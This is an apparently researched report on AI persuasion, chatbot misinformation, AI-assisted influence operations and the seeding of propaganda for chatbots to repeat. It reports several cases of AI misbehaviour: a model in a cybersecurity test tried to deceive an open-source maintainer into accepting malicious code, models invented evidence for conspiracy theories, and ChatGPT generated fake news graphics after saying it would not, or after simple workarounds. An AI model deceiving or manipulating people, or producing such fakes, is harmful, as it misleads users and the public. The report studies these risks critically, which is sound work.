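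Both kinds of test can also miss manipulation that a model uses to achieve another goal. In the summer of 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had asked it to influence anyone, but deceiving the maintainer would have helped it solve the technical challenge it had been given. Researchers who tell a model to persuade someone will not find this behaviour. They would have to search the records of ordinary tasks for attempts to influence the people involved.

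## Does lying make a model more persuasive?

The chatbots that change people's minds the most also tend to make the most false claims, but this doesn't show that the false claims are what persuade people. Experiments suggest that people respond to the amount of evidence a chatbot offers, and that a model pushed to offer a lot of it makes more mistakes. Inventing facts seems to help mainly when a model argues for something untrue, because it has less true evidence to use.

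### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is one of the largest studies of AI persuasion. In it, 19 models argued for 707 political positions in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points. A month later, around two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained.

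The researchers varied the models and their instructions, then measured the effect on persuasion and on the share of claims that were accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.6 points | Higher, if later training stays the same |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Sending the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
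| Training on successful conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for GPT-4o from March 2025 |

Changes after pretraining could affect persuasiveness more than model size does. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, but the gap between them was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

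The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need a leading company's model.

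Personalisation added only 0.4 points to persuasion on average. The personalised models received a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tested, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy replies may have contributed. But the number of claims could also explain why, in a later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over elite debaters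 when it had to write messages of human length at human speed.

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

A model with web search checked 466,769 claims from these conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

They also made more claims, about 22.5 per conversation instead of 5.6. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 true claims and 7 false ones, compared with 5 true and 1 false in an average conversation. The extra persuasion could have come from the additional true claims, the additional false ones, or both.

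AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Asked to defend a new tax, it may first cite a well-known figure for government revenue, then a local survey that it recalls poorly or not at all. The method that picks the most persuasive reply can make this worse, because it rewards a predicted change of opinion whether or not the reply is true. AISI presents the idea as a possible explanation that needs more research.

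Hackenburg and colleagues looked for signs that falsehood itself was persuasive. They found that a large Llama model was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also compared all the experimental conditions while holding the total number of claims constant, and conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive.

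That second result compares a false claim with a true one, but a model short of true claims has to either invent one or say nothing. If people can't tell the difference during a conversation, an invented statistic may persuade them about as well as a real one. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AI as equally persuasive when it tells the truth and when it lies. Lying might then make a model much more persuasive when it has little evidence, but it wouldn't help a model that has plenty of good evidence.

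### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a test of the second situation because most of them are false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to talk to a chatbot, which argued either for the theory or against it.

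The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, and the second used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. The model changed belief whether it argued for or against a theory, with no detectable difference in the strength of the effect, but arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes.

The fourth experiment gave the same permission to four newer models. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory:

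| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

When told to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. There was no control group without persuasion, so some of each change might have happened anyway. Comparing people who heard the case for a theory with those who heard the case against it avoids this problem, and the difference was about 40 points for each of the three models.

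Claude's share of false claims was less than half that of Grok or Gemini, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. This shows that a model can be highly persuasive without a high share of false claims. Claude might still have been more persuasive if it had lied more, since the models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.2 seldom argued for a conspiracy theory when the researchers asked it to. It openly refused in about 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in about 63%. People assigned to hear the case for a theory therefore came away believing it less.

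### What happened when the model had to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew the standard GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This weakened its case for conspiracy theories.

First, the model stopped arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often switched to presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, which lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Second, even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as that of the standard model with permission to invent. Its arguments against conspiracy theories were no less effective.

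This is the best evidence here that lying can help a model persuade. When allowed to make things up, the model was more than 50% more effective at promoting conspiracy theories, even excluding the conversations in which it changed sides. However, the comparison is between separate experiments, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. The instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious, which could have weakened its case even if the facts it used were the same.

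Much of the power to mislead, the remaining 64%, didn't depend on permission to lie. In the first three experiments, most of the claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

### Corrections and social media posts

Everyone who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory then read that the chatbot might have used false information. They also talked to a new chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

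This is encouraging, but it would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment. The correction came immediately, and the second chatbot had the first one's full transcript, including its secret instructions. Someone misled by a propagandist's chatbot may never hear a correction, and whoever offers one probably won't have the transcript.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Willingness to post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, just short of statistical significance, showed no clear change with Gemini, and fell by 21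 points with GPT-5.2.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, perhaps because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, a misled person may be less likely to mislead others. But the posts were imaginary, and many harmful decisions, such as refusing a vaccine because of a false story, don't involve posting anything.

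### Do chatbots misinform voters?

The researchers in these experiments told the chatbots which side to take. People who bring up politics with a chatbot usually want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that requests for information, writing and work on documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages in the conversations it examined.

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. In a separate experiment, 1,147 people researched two political topics, such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and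 false ones less.

Participants improved about as much with chatbots as with search, though the experiment can't exclude a moderate difference. The learning effect was 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

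A further experiment with 1,711 people tested versions of GPT-4o that were instructed to persuade or to flatter. Neither version left people detectably worse informed than ordinary GPT-4o did. This does not necessarily conflict with the large effects in the other studies, because participants here were looking up facts and were mainly tested on whether they believed particular true and false statements. A chatbot can change someone's opinion of an immigration policy without giving them a false belief about the number of immigrants.

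AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That conclusion is reasonable for a chatbot whose operator isn't trying to influence anyone. But the study covered one country, short sessions and models that are now old, and it left out models known for political bias.

A chatbot that openly campaigns can change how people say they would vote while relying mostly on relevant facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. People whose chatbot supported a candidate were more likely to back that candidate than people whose chatbot supported the rival, by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. Participants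 were asked how they would vote that day. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In Canada, the researchers also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Without facts and evidence, the chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre raised his vote by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. The instruction made no significant difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in a similar test in Poland. Facts therefore seem to help, but not equally in every campaign.

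Some of the claims were false even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Voters can therefore receive unequal amounts of false information even when nobody tells a model to lie.

### Accuracy rules as a defence

A company that wants to persuade people honestly can tell its chatbot to use only accurate information. A health service correcting vaccine rumours would probably lose little persuasiveness by doing this, since the same instruction did not make GPT-4o less persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories. But a propagandist who writes the chatbot's instructions can leave this one out.

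The rule can restrain a dishonest operator only if the model's developer sets it and the operator's instructions can't override it. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible, but the other three models lacked such protection. Anthropic's constitution forbids businesses from using Claude to deceive users against their interests, yet Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in nearly every conversation. Newer models may behave differently.

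Even a rule that always worked would cover only the developer's own models. A propagandist could switch to an open model and remove its safety training, as the researchers removed GPT-4o's in the first conspiracy experiment. The rule would still protect people who ask a popular chatbot questions, because the propagandist can't replace the model that answers them.

Telling a model to be accurate also doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, which may be why some claims in the election experiments were false. An operator could have a second model look up each claim before the user sees it, but this would add cost and delay because the conspiracy conversations typically contained 10 to 20 checkable claims supporting the chatbot's side.

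A strict rule could also block legitimate requests, such as a novelist asking for a conspiracy theorist's speech. The experiments did not measure this effect. It is also not always clear which claims are false. Some participants named the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. That question remains unresolved, so a developer that stopped its model from arguing for the theory would be taking sides.

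The most serious gap in these rules is that a model can still mislead people with selected facts. Suppose a chatbot is arguing that the Moon landings were fake. It can truthfully say that NASA erased the original recordings of the first landing and that no stars appear in the astronauts' photographs. It can leave out that broadcast copies survive, and that cameras set for the bright lunar surface can't capture faint stars.

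Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, and distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the overall conclusion. A rule that each claim must be true prohibits invented evidence but allows paltering. GPT-5.2 usually also rejected the conclusion itself, which is a better defence when the answer is well established. It offers little protection to a homeowner whose chatbot recommends a gas boiler and mentions only heat pump breakdowns, all of them real. That recommendation may be good or bad for the home, and a fact-checker can't mark it false.

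## How is false content produced and spread in bulk?

A chatbot conversation misleads one person at a time. To mislead a whole country, someone has to choose a story, write many versions of it, translate and adapt them, publish them under names that people trust, and find readers. Language models can do the writing and translating at very little expense. They help less with gaining trust, and many documented influence operations never reached many people.

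### Choosing a story

Propagandists can exploit a real grievance instead of inventing a story. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The first group's operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They took a regional American newspaper's reporting on electricity capacity prices, asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for higher household bills, and posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, so the deception was mainly that the operators posed as ordinary Americans.

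A model can suggest fifty angles on electricity prices in a minute, but it can't predict which one will catch on. In a planning document, the same operators described repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. Such tests only work if real people respond, and neither campaign seems to have drawn much response.

OpenAI has a stake in both campaigns. The first opposed the data centres that its business depends on, and the second had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. But OpenAI can read the operators' prompts, which outsiders can't, so its account of how the operators worked is better evidence than its view of what the campaigns meant for American politics.

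### Variants, translations and tailored versions

A platform can use a text search to find 500 accounts that post the same sentence, but a model can reword that sentence 500 times for almost nothing. The second group of accounts requested comments in bulk, often specifying a quantity, a character limit and a colloquial tone. One user called the accounts that posted them a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

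Translation now takes little effort too. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for text in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. They would once have needed a fluent writer for each language to avoid clumsy phrasing that could give them away. However, an operator who can't read Italian still can't judge whether an Italian joke is funny.

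The first group also reduced its clerical work by having ChatGPT extract usernames, format data for spreadsheets, polish work reports and write code to automate logging in to several platforms. This allows a small team to run more accounts.

Models will also adapt a false story to a particular audience. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues asked several models for false articles aimed at specific groups of readers. Most models complied, and asking for a personalised version made their safety filters less likely to intervene. Tailoring may now take almost no effort, but it may not achieve much either, because the persuasion experiments found little benefit from personalising a message.

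The tailoring in the Chinese operations was crude. The operators adapted the speaker more than the message, posing as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, studied by researchers at Vanderbilt University, describe a more ambitious system. *Προπαγάνδα μέσω AI* (Νιάκα, 2026) presents GoLaxy as an example of using AI to fit propaganda to each individual. The documents are weak evidence of what the company has achieved, because they may describe an ambition or a sales pitch rather than a working product.

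### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a language model

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles as propagandists have turned to generative AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines such a change at DCWeekly, a site that looked like a Washington news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked operation. One DCWeekly story falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two luxury yachts with American aid.

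At first, DCWeekly mostly copied other outlets' articles with light editing. In September 2023, its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles with a political slant, and accidentally left some of their instructions in the published text. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment with American readers, articles from after the change were about as persuasive as earlier ones.

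The operators therefore increased their output without an obvious loss of quality. That is useful to them even if nobody reads most of the articles, because a planted story looks more believable among hundreds of ordinary ones. But the study covers one site, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as how much they spent. The survey also gave people the articles to read, so it is good evidence of what happens when someone reads a DCWeekly article, but not of how well the site attracted readers.

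### Will a chatbot write fake news?

Early chatbots readily wrote false articles. In 2023, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false stories from its database. NewsGuard's *Trotz Versprechungen von OpenAI* reports that the GPT-3.5 version wrote 80 of them, and that two months later the GPT-4 version wrote all 100.

In an investigation published on 3 August 2026, the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for graphics and screenshots that looked like the work of real news organisations, mainly the German television news programme Tagesschau. It used eight false claims, including the resignation of the German chancellor, a Russian declaration of war and election fraud. The investigation seemed to show that little had changed, and other outlets then reported that chatbots produce fake news, but CORRECTIV had not asked for articles to publish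 as text.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* found that ChatGPT made the most convincing fakes. It produced most of the requested images immediately and usually made the rest after simple workarounds. In one run, it replied that it couldn't present an unsupported claim as fact under a real news brand, but generated the image anyway. Gemini also complied, but its images often contained garbled text. Copilot added a small "AI-Generated" label, and Meta AI produced something in only one case, without the false claim.

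The protections also depended on the news brand. Schäfer's *Fake News* reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate the New York Times or the BBC but imitated Tagesschau and the newspaper Bild, and that OpenAI gave CORRECTIV no specific explanation. Sommerhalder's *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (2026) describes similar results with Swiss media. CORRECTIV warns that other prompts or outlets could produce different results, and eight claims are too few for a meaningful success rate. One such fake, a false Tagesschau report about an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade, apparently made with ChatGPT, had spread on four social networks a few days earlier.

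A chatbot's answers to questions don't reliably predict what it will produce on request. *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a Brennan Center study in which text chatbots rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, though they often got details wrong. In the same study, image generators made convincing fakes supporting those theories. None of these newer tests repeats NewsGuard's, so they can't establish whether current models write fewer false articles than GPT-4 did.

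Refusals may matter less than such tests imply, because much of what a propagandist needs looks harmless. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but it wrote the comments about electricity bills. A complaint about a bill is ordinary on its own, and the request may give no sign that the person posting it will pretend to live in Ohio. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) accordingly classes disinformation as misuse of a model's normal abilities, separate from prompt injection and data poisoning.

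### False outlets and false authors

Readers judge a story partly by where it appears, so operators often imitate a trusted source. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that before four German elections in autumn 2026, dozens of fake posts used the logos of established news outlets to spread made-up scandals about politicians, including local candidates. Logos are easy to copy, but the real outlet can deny publishing the story.

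False content can be published through an invented institution, which has no real owner to object. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes a site that published a fake index of countries' "sovereignty" and relied on looking credible rather than on deepfakes or mass sharing by bots. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the operation also used the names of real researchers.

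*OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign* reports that OpenAI examined 36 of the institute's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes publishing old academic work under someone else's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotion, such as posts on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Telegram and Substack, and replies inviting real Substack users to subscribe. Copying already took little effort, so a model helped less with the articles than with the promotion, where each reply had to fit someone else's post.

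Another Russian operation put much more effort into appearing credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers this case and an Iranian one. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They recruited local people who apparently had no idea who was behind it and did their research in good faith. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own work. The operation therefore depended on hiring people, which language models haven't made cheap. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including fake leaked documents, and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI called the operation the "most complex"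 such attempt, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

The Iranian operators used real outlets to make their content credible. They invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and gave them biographies and social media profiles. *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft article and a publication's submission rules, then asked whether the draft fitted and how to improve it. Once they had approved the changes, they had ChatGPT write the email to the editor.

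OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in more than a dozen online outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The total includes republications, so there were fewer original articles, and some may not have contained a false claim. Many of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers.

ChatGPT helped with fluent English and a professional pitch, and needing both used to make it harder to pass off a fake freelancer. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's claim that AI gave these operators advantages in scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. An editor still had to accept each article. It is unknown how carefully the editors checked their contributors, but a video call or a request for a former employer's contact details would help test whether a freelancer was real, which a well-written email does not establish.

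### Is reach the real limit?

Simon argues that persuading people is the "easy" part of influencing them. Getting their attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. On this argument, a thousandfold increase in articles may have little effect, because people don't have a thousand times as many hours to read them.

Published cost estimates support this. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimated that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. Generating the text costs very little, but the campaign still has to pay to reach voters, so the total cost per persuaded voter falls by only about a quarter to a half.

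Bulk posting also loses much of AI's persuasiveness. In the large British experiment with 19 models, a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single fixed message, depending on the model. A comment under a news story is a fixed message, and people scrolling past it haven't agreed to a nine-minute discussion as the experiment's participants had.

Documented operations mostly fit Simon's argument. When OpenAI published its first report on such campaigns in 2024, its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, said that despite new technology they still faced "the old problem" of getting people to believe them (Michigan Public, 2024). Two years later, OpenAI rated the second Chinese campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. The campaign stayed on one platform, and most of its posts got little or no visible engagement.

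One reply to this argument is that a saving of a quarter to a half is substantial for a campaign in a close election, where a few thousand votes can matter. Another is that an operator can reach someone else's audience, as the Iranian group did when real outlets published its articles. That group is the best counterexample among these cases, although follower counts don't measure how many people read or believed an article.

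Companies that run popular chatbots already have people's attention, and a propagandist can try to reach the same users by publishing false pages for chatbots to find. But attention doesn't guarantee influence, since eight weeks of hidden political argument in a chatbot barely changed its users' views. Simon's argument therefore applies best to outsiders who post under unknown names, and less well to someone who owns a large outlet or can get published in one.

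### Swarms of AI accounts

Another reply is that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, so a propagandist may not have to persuade each reader with an argument. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that groups of AI agents could fake such agreement. Each agent would have a lasting identity and memory. With little human supervision, the agents would join online communities, pursue a common goal, write varied posts and adjust them to people's reactions.

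A swarm might spend months on a town's online forum posing as a nurse, a retired electrician and a student, chatting about bus timetables and football. When a vote on a new data centre approaches, all three oppose it, for different reasons and in different styles. Other residents might conclude that the town has turned against it, even if none of the arguments was any good.

Parts of this already exist. The Chinese operators created personas, wanted accounts that lasted, and planned to keep backup accounts and have accounts interact so that support would look natural. In the second campaign, accounts reposted one another's messages, and several quoted the same post within a few hours. But people ran these operations. They typed the prompts, ordered batches of comments and wrote reports on their work. The Iranian operators approved ChatGPT's edits before sending anything to an editor. In none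 of these cases did agents coordinate and adapt by themselves, which is the central feature of a swarm.

OpenAI might not be able to see such a swarm, because it can only examine how people use its own models. It notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises open models that run on local computers. The absence of a swarm from OpenAI's reports is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. The agents would have as much trouble finding an audience as any other group of accounts, although joining an existing community is a more promising way to find one than posting on X from accounts that nobody reads.

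### Do takedowns, labels and detectors work?

Banning an operation's accounts interrupts it, but determined operators come back. OpenAI first acted against STORM-2035, an Iranian operation, in August 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes more than a dozen fake personas on X and articles on five websites. According to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), in February 2025 the company banned five accounts that were linked to this and another Iranian operation and had produced a small number of posts and articles. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that by June the operation was again generating batches of comments in English and Spanish.

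The smaller output in February may mean that the first ban helped, but the figures include only what OpenAI found. Operators can also move their work to other tools after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after the company had exposed it and also tried to use other companies' AI tools to make videos. Measuring what bans prevent would require counting everything the operators produced, including with other models.

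Banning a ChatGPT account also doesn't remove anything from the web. The day after OpenAI exposed the Iranian journalists, Wannenmacher still found an article by a "Michael Harrison", one of the seven names, in the archive of an American outlet. A second site had republished it. The shared name doesn't prove that the article came from the operation, so editors have to investigate each article to avoid unfairly removing one by a real Michael Harrison.

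Provenance marks record where content came from, and include visible labels, signed information attached to a file, and hidden watermarks. The EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but Copilot was the only chatbot in CORRECTIV's test that put a visible label on its images. CORRECTIV published its results a day after that date, so it may have run some of the tests earlier. Even a labelled image offers limited protection, because someone can crop out a small label, and a screenshot usually loses the information attached to the original file. The plain "AI" label on a flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on users, although a label on a fake news report might work differently.

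Detectors are designed to identify AI writing without relying on a watermark. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it six months later. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 comments, such a detector would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 written by people. Newer detectors are much better on long passages, but a short comment gives any detector little text to analyse.

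Even a perfect detector of AI text would be unreliable at identifying propaganda. It would not flag the articles that the Burke Institute copied from human authors or the research by the Social Research Center's employees. It would flag a letter to a newspaper from an honest immigrant who used ChatGPT to correct the grammar.

Looking for coordinated behaviour avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. In the second Chinese campaign, several accounts that quoted the same post had all appeared in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. OpenAI treated these patterns as signs of a coordinated operation, and X appears to have suspended the accounts independently. The method works best against new, carelessly run accounts and would be less effective against a persona that had been posting about football for months. It also wouldn't help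 an editor who receives a single polished article from a stranger.

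## How do falsehoods return through chatbots, court filings and research papers?

A propaganda site with almost no human readers can influence people if a chatbot repeats its claims. Suppose a boiler company publishes a page falsely claiming that heat pumps are about to lose their safety certificate. Hardly anyone visits the page, but a few small news sites copy the claim and someone adds it to an online encyclopedia. A homeowner then asks a chatbot whether heat pumps are safe. The chatbot searches the web, finds the encyclopedia and the news sites, and repeats the claim with three references. All three trace back to the company's page, but they look like independent sources to the homeowner.

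Falsehoods can also spread this way by accident. If a chatbot hallucinates a government grant and an installer copies it onto a website, the next chatbot that searches for grants can cite that website. In both cases, someone publishes a falsehood, other pages or official records copy it, and a model retrieves it or learns it in training. The model then repeats it to new readers, some of whom publish it again.

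LLM grooming is the deliberate form of this loop. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) credits the term to the American Sunlight Project, a US research group. The two forms need different remedies. Looking up the grant can stop an accidental loop, but a propagandist whose page is blocked can publish another.

### The fake rock stars

In March 2026, videos on social media appeared to show the rock singers Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers at the Armenian news outlet CivilNet found that someone had faked them from genuine footage. Months later, the fact-checkers asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*).

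The question was part of a larger test of seven false stories about Armenia, published in September 2026. For each story, the team wrote a neutral question, a question that assumed the falsehood was true, and an instruction to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for the falsehood. They put each prompt twice in each of three languages (Armenian, Russian and English) to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, which produced 504 answers. Two language models scored the answers, and the fact-checkers reviewed the scores.

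Neutral questions produced 12 wrong answers out of 168. Eleven were among the 24 answers about the artists (46%), and only one was among the 144 answers about the other six stories. The chatbots were wrong slightly less often on questions with a false premise than on neutral ones, perhaps because an obvious falsehood is easier for a model to recognise. The role-playing instruction produced propaganda in 53.3% of cases, but someone who gives that instruction is asking for propaganda, so this result is weak evidence of what ordinary users would encounter.

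The test shows that an ordinary question can lead a chatbot to make a false claim that fact-checkers have already debunked, but it can't establish that the videos caused the answers. In the examples Hovhannisyan and colleagues give, Claude named Serj Tankian, the Armenian-American singer of System of a Down, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. The fact-checkers found no such criticism from any of the three. The chatbots didn't name Mustaine or Filth in these examples. The models may have picked up the general story and added names, or they may have hallucinated without drawing on the videos, since a famous singer of Armenian descent is a plausible guess.

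The question was also broader than the false story, so genuine criticism from any well-known artist would make "yes" correct, and the fact-checkers could have missed some. Asking the same question about the leader of a similar country that had no fake videos would help identify the cause. If the chatbots answered "yes" about as often, the videos would be an unlikely explanation. Recording which web pages each chatbot retrieved would also help.

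### How often do chatbots repeat Russian propaganda?

Most research on LLM grooming concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some reach readers through more trusted pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that link to the network, and ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* covers links from hundreds of other pages.

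In a March 2025 NewsGuard audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers, and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

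In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. They put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

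Nearly all of the 34 citations came from narrow questions, such as ones about details of biological laboratories that appeared only in Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would also have appeared in answers to broader questions. But their test was small, conducted in English on a single day, and they concede that they can't completely rule out hallucination.

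Later audits have also produced very different figures. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes work by Demos, a British think tank, on claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined which sources AI assistants cited during Latvia's parliamentary election. Greene and Shapiro (2026) conducted the largest audit of answers about Ukraine, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, using a system they built to generate questions automatically from both propaganda and ordinary news.

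| Audit | Answers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416, on known Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim |
| GDI | 256, on contested or false claims in data voids | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
| Demos, in InternetUA | 3,000, on the foundation's claims | About one in six supported the claim; 52% rebutted it |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263, on the election | Hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
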